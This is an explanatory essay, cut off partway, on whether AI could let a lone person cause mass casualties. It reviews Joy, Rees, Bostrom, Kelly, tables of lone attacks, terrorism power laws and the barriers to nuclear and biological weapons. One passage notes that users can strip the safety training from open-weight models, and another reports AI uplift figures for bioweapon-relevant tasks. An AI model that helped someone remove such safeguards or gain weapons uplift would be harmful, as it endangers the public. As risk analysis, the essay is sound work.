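# AI and the Destructive Power of a Single Person: Fast Spread, Gradual Spread and the Record So Far

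## The argument and where it came from

For more than a century, writers and scientists have worried that technology would one day let a single person do damage that once took an army. Their concern is *destructive reach*, the most harm one person could cause acting alone with the tools and knowledge available to them. Someone with a knife might kill a handful of people before others intervene, while someone with an engineered virus that spreads from person to person might kill millions. People who make the argument today add that artificial intelligence (AI) could supply the missing expertise, allowing an unstable or malicious person without training or accomplices to attempt what used to take a state or a large team.

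No individual has yet caused a catastrophe on that scale, but people have long predicted one. The predictions differ in important ways because each author worried about a slightly different danger.

### From the handbag to the data centre

H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, three decades before anyone built one. The narrator remarks that before the war everybody knew a man could "carry about in a handbag" enough energy to wreck half a city, and that "any little body of malcontents" could make use of it. Yet in the novel, air crews fighting for governments drop the bombs on Berlin and the sea dykes of Holland. A government also dropped the first real atomic bombs used in war. In 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society could continue to exist or must destroy itself. Contributors to the discussion forum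 LessWrong count that speech among the forerunners of the modern argument, but Russell was talking about war between nations.

In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, focused the argument on individuals. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) began with why twentieth-century weapons had been hard to get. A nuclear bomb required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological programmes also tended to be large. Joy argued that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) would need no big facilities or rare materials, so knowledge alone would be enough. An engineered organism or a tiny robot might also copy itself, whereas a bomb goes off once. Joy concluded that the world stood on the edge of "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Later authors have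 relied mostly on the biological part of the argument.

Three years later Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, published a book called *Our Final Century* and also made his case in newspapers. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, Rees (2003) imagined "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine", where one irrational act, or even one mistake, would kill everyone. He doubted that the world could reach that point, because it would be too unstable, like a very tall house of cards. He did expect a lesser stage, in which millions of people could each cause something as bad as the worst terrorist attacks of the day. His argument did not depend on people becoming worse. In an interview for Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, he said that a small fraction of people had always had destructive leanings, and that the damage one of them could do had been limited.

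Rees attached numbers and dates to all this, which few others have done. The best-known number is a 50 per cent chance that civilisation would suffer, within the century, a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. That estimate covers environmental disasters and other hazards as well as lone individuals, and it refers to a setback rather than extinction. Turney (2003), in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, called it "pretty much guesswork". A second forecast is more directly about individuals. Shortly before the book appeared, Times Higher Education relayed a report of Rees saying that in 20 to 25 years ordinary individuals would hold power comparable to that of nuclear-armed states, which means between 2023 and 2028 if counted from 2003.

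*Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), which Rees wrote with the Harvard cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, gives the terms of a bet between them. Rees wagered that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting before 2021. Pinker took the other side in 2017, for $400. Covid-19 then easily passed the casualty threshold. The bet excluded natural pandemics, but neither man thought he could rule out a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan, so in 2021 they left the bet unsettled. Even a win for Rees on those grounds would have been little evidence about lone attackers, because a laboratory leak is an accident at an institution.

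AI became a serious part of the argument in 2015, when Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI to spread AI as widely as possible. The journalist Steven Levy asked them whether a "Dr. Evil" would also benefit. Altman replied that most people are good, and that many AIs in many hands would restrain the occasional bad actor. The blogger Scott Alexander answered in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* with a parable that starts from Wells's handbag bomb. Some well-meaning people fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invent a version that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T engine, and they send the instructions to every household. The world is destroyed within a week, which could happen through carelessness alone because the bomb can easily go off while someone is building it. Alexander was more afraid of AI escaping everyone's control than of Dr.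 Evil, but his parable shifted the dispute to who should have the tools, and how quickly.

The most prominent recent statement of the argument is *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published on 26 January 2026. Amodei quotes Joy's passage on extreme individuals and applies it to AI systems that anyone can rent. He argues that the people able to commit mass murder have rarely been the people who want to, and that AI would remove this protection. Amodei sells the technology in question, which gives him inside knowledge and also a stake in how people see it. He hedges a good deal, writing that his concerns could turn out to be moot and that he would bet against a biological attack happening the moment it becomes widely possible. He also rejects Joy's remedy, which was to give up whole fields of research. Kahn (2026),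 in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, judged the essay more valuable for its remedies than for its warnings.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In 2019, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worry an exact form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Roughly, the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's precise version is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

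Two phrases in that sentence need unpacking. The "semi-anarchic default condition" is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has no dependable way of solving global coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake.
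- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the *apocalyptic residual*.

"Devastation" means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people, more than a thousand times the casualty figure in Rees's bet.

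Bostrom considers the truth of the hypothesis "an open question", though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation would not necessarily be doomed, because the "unless" clause allows for avoiding devastation, though this would require far more policing and global government than exists today.

The hypothesis is also wider than the argument about lone individuals. It covers governments with a strong incentive to strike first, and millions of people who each pollute a little. Only Bostrom's Type-1 danger concerns individuals or small groups with highly destructive tools, and he illustrates it with an imaginary history in which nuclear bombs are easy to make at home. Even this type does not require one person to be able to end civilisation. A technology qualifies if it makes extreme harm moderately easy, or if it makes moderate harm so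 easy that hundreds of people each destroy a city. A lone attack that killed five million people would fall far below Bostrom's threshold but would still be a catastrophe, so the argument about individuals can be right even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is false.

### The argument in five premises

Put together from these sources, the argument runs as follows.

1. One person's destructive reach grows with technology.
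2. AI extends that reach to people who have neither skill nor helpers.
3. Among enough people, someone will use it.
4. Defences will not adjust in time.
5. The quiet record so far does not refute the first four premises.

The danger arises only if premises 1 to 4 are all true. If AI extends nobody's reach, the number of murderous people matters no more than it did before. If defences adjust quickly, widespread reach is survivable. Premise 5 answers the objection that people have been giving this warning since 1914 and it has not come true. If premise 5 is false, the record counts as evidence against the rest of the argument. Its truth would remove the objection but give no positive reason to believe the other four premises.

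In his case against Rees, Pinker multiplied the number of people eager for senseless destruction, which he took to be small, by the fraction of them with the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a dangerous microbe. The product is tiny. Premise 2 is that AI will raise that fraction. This would not change the number of people who want destruction, so the argument relies on premise 3 for that part. Bostrom supports premise 3, arguing that some small share of humanity would choose any act, however immoral or self-defeating, whether from hatred, delusion or a wish to see what happens. Pinker also objects that complex plots tend to collapse through mishaps, incompetence, defection and surveillance, and better advice does not obviously remove this objection.

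Researchers measure the effect described in premise 2 as *uplift*, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when AI help is added to what they already have. Suppose someone has a one-in-ten chance of repairing a broken laptop with a manual and a search engine. A technician on the phone who raises that to three in ten has tripled it. Amodei makes a similar comparison and reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 pointed to AI "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several areas relevant to biological weapons. How much such an increase matters depends on the starting chance. Tripling one in a thousand gives three in a thousand, while tripling three in ten gives nine in ten.

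How far uplift reaches depends on who can get the model and on what terms. Companies run many of the strongest models on their own computers, where they can refuse a request or close an account. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download, run and alter. Users can therefore remove its safety training, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

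Premise 4 is about timing. *Gradual spread* means that powerful tools reach many people after defences, laws and habits have adjusted to them; *fast spread* means that the tools arrive first. Cars reached most households over decades, which gave governments time to introduce driving tests and speed limits, and parents time to teach children to look both ways. If every adult in a town had received a car on the same day, with no traffic lights and no idea how to brake, cars would have killed far more people per mile. The speed of spread is separate from the speed of invention. A laboratory could make a sudden advance and keep it private for years, or improve its models slowly and release each one worldwide immediately.

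### The power to destroy and the power to command

People on both sides of this debate often mean different things when they talk about individuals with too much power. *Outsized power* is power far beyond what others can check, and it can be a power to destroy or a power to command. Joy's essay contains both. The passage that first alarmed him describes a future in which a tiny elite controls the machines, no longer needs anybody's labour, and may decide to eliminate the rest of humanity. Joy read it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and learned only when he turned the page that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber". Kaczynski, a mathematician who feared the power to command, used the power to destroy when he killed three people with home-made bombs over 17 years. Joy remarked that we are lucky Kaczynski was not a molecular biologist.

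A related distinction is between absolute power, which is what a person can do to the world, and relative power, which is how that compares with what everyone else can do in return. Ruling people depends on relative power, because a ruler has to be stronger than those who would resist. For this reason, when Amodei writes about seizing power, he worries chiefly about governments and large companies. But someone with very little relative power can still cause destruction if the harm is much easier to cause than to prevent. In a village of thatched houses in a dry summer, a man who owns the only box of matches can threaten his neighbours and give them orders. If every household gets a box, he loses that authority, but many more people could each burn the village down.

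Gradual spread may therefore limit a person's advantage over others, and their power to command them, without reducing the harm that person could do. Altman's reply to Levy works best against a single AI vastly stronger than all the others. Against a Dr. Evil who wants only to kill, it works if the other AIs can detect or block the attack, which depends on the weapon. Joy reports a similar reply from the computer designer Danny Hillis, who responded to his fears by saying that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis was talking about humans merging with robots, however, and getting used to a technology does little to protect people from someone who means to use it as a weapon.

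Amodei fears that a country or company with the best AI could use it to build the next generation sooner than its rivals, and keep widening its lead. Wide access to older models would then do little to restrain whoever held the newest one.

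## Has one person's power to kill really grown?

Premise 1, that one person's destructive reach grows with technology, seems obvious, and the usual support for it is a list of increasingly destructive weapons. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives figures for such a list. A person with a rock in the Stone Age could perhaps harm 5 people, and a few hundred years ago someone with a bomb could harm 100. In 1945 one person with a nuclear weapon could harm 250,000. A nuclear winter today, in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sun and harvests fail, would harm almost 5 billion people, or 60 per cent of humanity. The last item is an AI more powerful than every earlier tool, with which a single person might harm everybody.

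Destructive reach covers only what someone can do alone, and only the lower rungs meet that condition. Nobody needs help to use a rock, and the figure for the bomb is about right. In December 1875 Alexander Keith, a Canadian planning an insurance fraud, sent a dynamite time bomb to the docks at Bremerhaven as cargo for a passenger steamer. It went off early, during loading, and killed about 81 people. The steamer already had 400 passengers, so an explosion at sea might have killed several hundred.

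The nuclear rung is different because no individual has ever built and used an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project, which built the first ones, employed about 130,000 people. A nuclear winter would take a war between states, which one leader might order but other people would have to carry out. The power of the AI on the top rung is an assumption by Grey and Segerie, not an observation, so it is not evidence of a trend.

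### Lethality per weapon and per dollar

Colonel Trevor Dupuy produced a more careful version of the ladder in 1964, when he scored the killing potential of weapons for the US Army. His index combines the number of possible targets per strike with range, accuracy, reliability, mobility and relative effect, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *This Is the Deadliest Weapon in History* (2023). A sword scores 20. An earlier 24/7 Wall St. article (2022) gives a 25-megaton hydrogen bomb a score of 210 billion, about ten billion times the sword's. The bomb's score exceeds the number of people alive, so it is not a forecast of deaths. The index also does not account for how many people it takes to make and deliver a weapon.

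Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, plotted Dupuy's index in November 2018. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the result in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Lethality per weapon rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but when Sandberg divided it by cost, the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons came out about equal. He added that the heavier weapons need big support teams, and that he had "not found any strong trend in small actor damage".

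Sandberg's comparison was a social media post that showed no calculations, and there is little to check it against. A writer at The Dupuy Institute, which continues Dupuy's research, reports never having seen an analysis that compares lethality with cost. But the history of explosives points the same way. *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (AI Impacts, 2025) finds that the first nuclear weapons increased explosive power per kilogram by about as much as 7,000 years of earlier progress would have, but brought no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace, 2015) estimates that making one more early 200-kiloton weapon cost about $25 million, or $125 for the equivalent of a ton of TNT.

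Cost per unit of killing power matters more to a government than to a lone attacker, because one person can afford, carry and fire a rifle but can't buy a thousandth of a nuclear bomb. A commenter on Hanson's post also pointed out that price doesn't stop a thief. The per-dollar figures therefore remove one reason to believe that one person's power to kill has risen steadily, but they don't show that it has stayed flat.

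### Kelly's theorem

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed as a theorem in 2012 that one person's power to kill "has not increased over time". In The Technium's *Myth of the Lone Villain*, he argued that someone working alone today can kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago.

Kelly asked weapons experts how many people a single user could kill with various weapons, and found nothing that raised the number above the hundreds. A person could kill hundreds long ago by setting a fire, poisoning people or sinking a boat, and machine guns and drones allow a similar number. Kelly said proper research would require going through news reports of mass murders, which he had not done, and he asked readers to send him counterexamples.

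Kelly thought the rule might hold for teams as well. On 11 September 2001, 19 hijackers killed about 3,000 people, or roughly 150 each. The number per person is far lower if the rest of al-Qaeda's leaders and supporters are counted too. For Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Kelly divided a range of 100,000 to 400,000 deaths by the 130,000 people who worked on the Manhattan Project, which gives about one to three deaths per participant.

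Kelly counted different people in these two ratios, though. He left out the engineers who designed and built the hijacked airliners, but included everyone who worked on making the atomic bombs. If he had counted only the people who used the weapon, the ratio for Hiroshima would have been thousands of deaths for each of the dozen or so men on the plane. The choice affects the conclusion, because a lone attacker who can steal or hijack a finished technology does not have to repeat the work of inventing and building it.

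Kelly's explanation is more useful than his arithmetic. He argued that people are hard to kill, and that killing more of them at once is more complicated and so takes more people. Each extra person may refuse, and the more terrible the project, the harder it is to recruit people or find the money. Someone who wants to build a weapon that could destroy a city needs a place to test it, as well as engineers and suppliers who will stay willing and quiet. Kelly applied the same reasoning to an engineered disease. He thought a group could make one but a single person could not, partly because it is so hard to test a disease alone without killing yourself or your family.

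The need for helpers did not stop the Manhattan Project. It was able to recruit 130,000 people because they were working for a government at war and most of them did not know what they were making. The need for helpers mainly holds back someone whose aim nearly everybody rejects. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual fits that description well, so Kelly's point is a serious objection to the argument about individuals, though it is little reassurance about states.

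Kelly also considered the hijackers' method of turning an existing machine into a weapon. He argued that societies remove the most dangerous possibilities as they adopt a technology, for instance by keeping things that can explode far from homes, and he expected the same to happen with drones. This assumes that the rules come before the attack, which is the opposite of premise 4.

### The deadliest lone attacks

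Many people in technology, Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias, were warning that small groups and individuals could do ever more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes. He doubted this because nobody had shown him a "data series" with that trend for any of these harms.

The table below is a rough first list of some of the deadliest attacks by a person acting alone outside war. The attacks span a range of periods and methods, and the death counts exclude the attacker.

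| Year | Place | Means | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1789 | Senlis, France | Gun and explosives | 26 |
| 1875 | Bremerhaven, Germany | Dynamite bomb | about 81 |
| 1927 | Bath Township, Michigan | Mainly explosives | about 45 |
| 1938 | Tsuyama, Japan | Gun and blades | 30 |
| 1964 | Airliner over California | Gun, fired at the pilots | 43 |
| 1982 | Uiryeong, South Korea | Guns and explosives | 56–62 |
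| 1990 | The Bronx, New York | Arson | 87 |
| 1999 | EgyptAir 990, Atlantic Ocean | Airliner | 216 (disputed) |
| 2003 | Daegu, South Korea | Arson | 192 |
| 2011 | Oslo and Utøya, Norway | Bomb and guns | 77 |
| 2015 | Germanwings 9525, French Alps | Airliner | 149 |
| 2016 | Nice, France | Lorry | 86 |
| 2017 | Las Vegas, Nevada | Guns | 60 |
| 2024 | Zhuhai, China | Car | 38 |

The EgyptAir entry is disputed because American investigators concluded that a co-pilot crashed the plane deliberately, while the Egyptian authorities blamed a mechanical fault. A few worse events are missing. In 1961 a fire at a circus in Niterói, Brazil, killed 503 people, but three men started it. Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in 2014 with 239 people aboard, and nobody has recovered its flight recorders. The crash of Air India flight 171 in June 2025 killed 260 people after both engine fuel switches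 moved to the cut-off position. Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026) reports that by late July 2026 investigators had found no fault in the switches' locking mechanism and had not yet issued their final report. The absence of a fault does not establish that a pilot moved the switches on purpose.

The highest toll in the table rises from 26 in 1789 to about 200 around the year 2000, which seems to support premise 1, but counts from before 1900 are patchy, and a killing in a remote place could easily have left no record. Every toll also stays within Kelly's range of hundreds. The Daegu fire is the best case for his theorem. Kim Dae-han, an unemployed former taxi driver, carried two milk cartons of flammable liquid on to an underground train and lit them. The fire spread to a second train that had stopped at the station, and 192 people died. Fire is an ancient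 weapon, yet this one killed far more people than the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas and the 2001 anthrax letters combined.

Modern technology gave Kim his target by putting hundreds of people in closed carriages underground, with a second train on the way. But crowded ships and wooden buildings existed 2,000 years ago, so an arsonist then could probably have killed hundreds too, as Kelly supposed. The table goes back less than 250 years, so it cannot confirm this.

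The series for guns is better documented. The record death toll for a mass shooting in the United States was 15 in 1966 and rose to 22 in 1984, 23 in 1991, 32 in 2007, 49 in 2016 and 60 in 2017. These rising records don't by themselves show that one person's power to kill has grown, though they look like what Hanson asked for. A record can only go up, and the record for the wettest day will be broken now and then even if the climate never changes. The South Korean gunman of 1982 also killed about as many people as the Las Vegas gunman did 35 years later.

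Deaths from deliberate crashes by airline pilots rose between 1991 and 2020, while deaths from accidents fell. In the last decade of that period, deliberate acts by pilots were the second most common cause of death in crashes of Western-built airliners. But the total could have risen because there were more such crashes, and Premise 1 is about the most harm one person could do in a single attempt.

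### How the sizes of attacks are distributed

A list of the worst cases is a poor way to measure something this uneven. Statisticians have studied the sizes of terrorist attacks more systematically and found a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which most attacks are small but a few are many times larger than the rest.

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) found that small and large attacks follow the same power law, in which the probability that an attack kills *x* people is proportional to *x*<sup>−α</sup>. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) estimated α at about 2.4 for attacks that killed at least ten people, using a database of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. The probability that an attack kills *at least* *x* people is then proportional to *x*<sup>−1.4</sup>, so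 attacks that kill at least 1,000 people are about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 100.

Clauset and Woodard tested whether the attacks of 11 September were a freak event. They removed them from the data, drew many random samples from the remaining attacks, and fitted several possible curves to the large attacks in each sample. They then used each curve to estimate the probability of at least one attack of that size over the whole period, which came to between 11 and 35 per cent. The result barely changed when they used only attacks up to 1998, so an analyst could have made a similar estimate before 11 September.

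This research offers evidence both for and against premise 1. The power-law pattern lasted for 40 years, despite the spread of suicide attacks and the collapse of many terrorist organisations. If technology had steadily increased what attackers could do, very large attacks should have become a bigger share of the total, but no such shift stands out. That favours Kelly and Hanson, although most of the data concern groups rather than individuals, and the period ends in 2007.

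On the other hand, a heavy tail makes the absence of deadlier attacks so far less reassuring. The attacks of 11 September killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest event in the data. Someone judging by the worst attack before 2001 might have concluded that terrorists could kill about 500 people at most. The ceiling of about 200 deaths in the table of lone attackers could be just as misleading. The curve doesn't show where the true limit is either. Extending it far beyond the data implies that an attack with a million deaths is about 3,400 times rarer than one the size of 11 September. That estimate holds only if attackers keep using the same kinds of means, and Rees and Amodei are worried about a new kind of weapon.

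Some evidence also bears on whether bigger attacks need more people. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) describes a theory in which terrorist cells merge and break up over time. The theory predicts an α of 2.5, close to the measured value. If large attacks come from large cells, this agrees with Kelly. But Clauset and Woodard report that the power-law pattern appears not to depend on the type of weapon or on how many members an organisation has. This makes the link between cooperation and killing look weaker than Kelly suggested, though it does not refute him, because an organisation's membership is not the same as the number of people behind one attack.

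### Why a flat record can hide a rising limit

The number of people whom lone attackers have killed depends on who tried, what they chose to do and how well it went. Destructive reach is the most that any of them could have done, and one can change without the other. For example, the top speed of ordinary family cars rose for decades while motorway traffic stayed close to the legal limit, so a record of motorway speeds would not have shown how fast the cars could go.

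Airline pilots are an example from the table. In 2015 the Germanwings co-pilot Andreas Lubitz locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew a passenger jet into a mountain, killing 149 people. The two planes that hit the World Trade Center on 11 September killed about 2,750. Those hijackers had to take control by force, which a pilot like Lubitz doesn't need to do. One person has therefore probably been able to kill more than a thousand people since large passenger jets arrived, several times the worst toll in the table. This is a counterexample to Kelly's theorem if the theorem concerns what a person *can* do, which is how he worded it. It is a modest one, because only trained pilots with access to an airliner could do this, and airlines try to screen them.

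Cyberattacks may show a similar gap between what has happened and what could happen. Grey and Segerie write of "cyberattack overhangs", meaning devastating attacks that are already possible but have not happened because the attackers held back. Their example is a state, China, whose hackers have reportedly gained access to critical infrastructure in the United States. Better protection can also hide an increase in the power to kill. If weapons become more dangerous while ambulances get faster and surgeons get better, the number of deaths might not change.

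Better evidence would have to come from somewhere other than death tolls:

- **Failed plots.** If individual reach is growing, lone plotters should be getting further with ambitious schemes, and plots of a given size should involve fewer people than they used to.
- **Accidents.** These show how much harm a system allows when nobody intends any. A single faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights, stopped bank payments and made hospitals cancel surgery, at a cost of more than $5 billion. The mistake was a company's, but it shows how far one bad file can travel.
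- **Trials.** Researchers can give people without training a harmless task that needs the same skills as a dangerous one, and repeat the trial as the tools improve. If the share who succeed alone rises, so has reach, whether or not anyone has yet attacked.

On present evidence, premise 1 overstates the history. One person's power to kill has not grown in step with the power of weapons, and most of the increase in weapons' power has gone to states and large teams. A weaker version of the premise still holds, in which one person's power to kill grows when people build something powerful and leave it where one person can take control of it. Joy feared that knowledge alone would come to give individuals this kind of power.

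Kelly expects the limit to hold in future because a lone killer needs human helpers. A chemist or mechanic who does part of the work can ask what it is for, walk out or call the police. A machine can do the same work without moral objections, unless somebody has built in a refusal that the user cannot remove. Grey and Segerie expect AI to let one motivated person do what used to take teams of experts. Some of Kelly's obstacles would remain, because software cannot by itself supply materials or a place to test a weapon. But his reason fails if machines can replace the helpers, because greater destructive power would then no longer require more people to agree to it.

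## Why nuclear and biological weapons have stayed out of individual hands

Even someone who could replace human helpers with machines would still need the right materials and skills. A nuclear bomb requires material that almost nobody outside a government can get. Materials are less of an obstacle for a biological weapon, but making one takes practical skill that few people have. This difference matters for premise 2 because AI can give advice much more easily than it can provide nuclear material.

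### The nuclear bottleneck

Every type of nuclear explosive needs material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, according to Friess, Kütt and colleagues in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*. The most common of these *fissile materials* are highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and a bomb takes several kilograms. Natural uranium is fairly common, but less than 1 per cent of it is the form that bombs need, and concentrating that form takes an industrial plant. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so governments make it in reactors and extract it from the highly radioactive fuel.

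Uranium enrichment plants are expensive and hard to hide. Iran built its Fordow plant inside a mountain, and the American, British and French governments still exposed it in 2009, before it had enriched any uranium. A private individual would have far less money and no army to guard the site.

Secrecy about the design is a much weaker barrier. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, describes how the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California tested this barrier in the mid-1960s. The laboratory hired two newly qualified physicists, David Dobson and Robert Selden, to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. After three person-years they had a credible design. The participants later told journalists that a bomb built from it would have been about as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

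Dobson and Selden worked only on paper, though, and the US Energy Department has withheld the official conclusions about whether their design was workable. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible. General Leslie Groves, director of the Manhattan Project, had called this the big secret, and the United States revealed it in 1945. Burr concludes that access to fissile material is still the main obstacle. If so, an AI that explained bomb design to an amateur would help with a part of the job that two beginners managed 60 years ago.

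The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that the world had about 1,810 tonnes of fissile material at the start of 2025, enough for tens of thousands of bombs. Nuclear-armed states own about 97 per cent of it. By the panel's figures, less than a tenth of the total is under international safeguards or monitoring, so the main barrier between individuals and this material is the guards and record-keeping of the governments that own it.

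This protection therefore depends on those governments staying competent. The US National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) concludes that terrorists could carry out a nuclear attack only with a state's help or through the failure of a state and its controls. It does not foresee an imminent attack, but it warns that Russia is no longer a partner in securing nuclear material and that nuclear power is spreading to countries with little experience of protecting it.

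Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency counted 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside official control. The count is a poor guide to how close anyone has come to getting a nuclear bomb, because it includes improper disposal as well as theft and covers material that could never fuel a nuclear explosion. Some of that material could be used in a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactivity. The National Academies consider this a more likely terrorist weapon than a nuclear bomb because the ingredients are easier to get, but it would kill far fewer people.

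### Nine nuclear states

In 1960, while running for president, John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 nations might have a nuclear capacity by 1964 (reprinted in Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). China became the fifth nuclear power in 1964. Kennedy had already given later dates in *The President's News Conference* (1963), where he feared ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25.

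More than half a century later, nine countries have nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, and estimates that together they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. No individual or terrorist group is believed ever to have had a nuclear weapon.

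Kennedy's forecast was a warning about what might happen if talks on a nuclear test ban failed. A partial ban followed within months, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970. Bostrom gives such treaties part of the credit for the low number of nuclear-armed countries. Many countries could build a bomb but have chosen not to. Japan, for example, owns more than 44 tonnes of separated plutonium. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

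The record is good evidence that a terrible weapon can spread much more slowly than well-informed people expect. But it concerns governments, which have reason for restraint because allies protect them and an enemy could bomb their cities in return. Neither reason applies to a person who wants to destroy things and does not mind dying. The shortage of fissile material is the main reason individuals have not acquired nuclear weapons. That shortage does not restrain the heads of nuclear states, some of whom can order an attack on their own authority.

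### Easy nukes

In a scenario he calls "easy nukes", Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb had not needed fissile material. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In Bostrom's imaginary version, Szilard realises that anyone could make a nuclear bomb by arranging a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in a particular way.

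Szilard wants to keep the discovery secret, so he has to persuade other physicists not to publish anything that leads to it. They have little reason to listen unless he tells them why, which would let more people in on the secret. Other scientists will eventually work it out anyway. A government could close every university physics department, but the dismissed physicists would wonder what the danger was, and some would guess it.

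In Bostrom's thought experiment, where people can build a nuclear bomb from metal, glass and a battery, a government could try to restrict the ingredients. It could not ban metal, because civilisation depends on it. The police might seize batteries and stop factories from making glass, but old pieces of glass would lie around for years. Meanwhile, extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what happens would destroy many cities. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, governments respond with constant surveillance, raids on private homes and execution on the spot. In the pessimistic version, society splits into factions that fight nuclear civil wars until hardly anyone is left who can build a bomb.

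Bostrom argues that nuclear bombs are hard to build because the laws of physics happened to work out that way, not because of wise policy, and that nobody could be sure of this in advance. A sceptic might reply that luck had little to do with it, because releasing so much energy will always take unusual materials. That reply is weaker for biology, because a contagious disease doesn't need much energy at the start and multiplies inside the people it infects.

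### How ease and harm trade off

Bostrom then varies how easy the weapon is to make and how much harm it does. If anyone could make a portable hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, civilisation would clearly be in danger. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky bomb with a yield of a few kilotons, less than the Hiroshima bomb. Bostrom thinks the great majority of cities might escape destruction. In "moderately easy bio-doom", five semi-skilled people also need a year, but they make a disease that can kill billions after a single release. He expects civilisation would then probably last only a few years.

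A made-up example shows why the results are so different. Suppose 100 teams try, and each has a 3 per cent chance of success, so about three succeed. If each successful team sets off a small bomb that kills 50,000 people, about 150,000 people die. That would be horrific, but civilisation would survive. If the teams are instead making a disease that kills 2 billion people, one success is enough for devastation in Bostrom's sense, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 95 per cent.

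Suppose that an ordinary person, working alone, can make a large bomb that kills 3 million people. Killing 1.2 billion people, which is roughly Bostrom's threshold, would take 400 such attackers, or one person in every 20 million. A very easy weapon that does moderate harm can therefore be as dangerous as a moderately easy weapon that does extreme harm.

"Moderate" harm here means the loss of a city. If hundreds of people each destroyed a city, governments could react after the first few attacks, though Bostrom expects the first attack to give other people the idea. But a disease that killed billions after one release might leave no time to learn from the mistake.

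### Why skill matters more in biology

Governments cannot lock up dangerous microbes the way they lock up plutonium. Smallpox officially survives in only two laboratories, but many other dangerous microbes live in nature, and hospitals and researchers keep samples to diagnose and treat disease. Unlike plutonium, microbes also multiply, so a small sample can be grown into a large one. Much of the equipment needed to make a biological weapon is also found in ordinary university and vaccine laboratories, so a satellite photograph would not show what a laboratory was being used for.

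Skill is harder to get. *Tacit knowledge* is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. A beginner who follows a bread recipe exactly may still bake a flat loaf because they don't know how the dough should feel. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of terrorist weapons programmes, as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas with chemical weapons a person with the right training can follow the recipe.

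### Aum Shinrikyo

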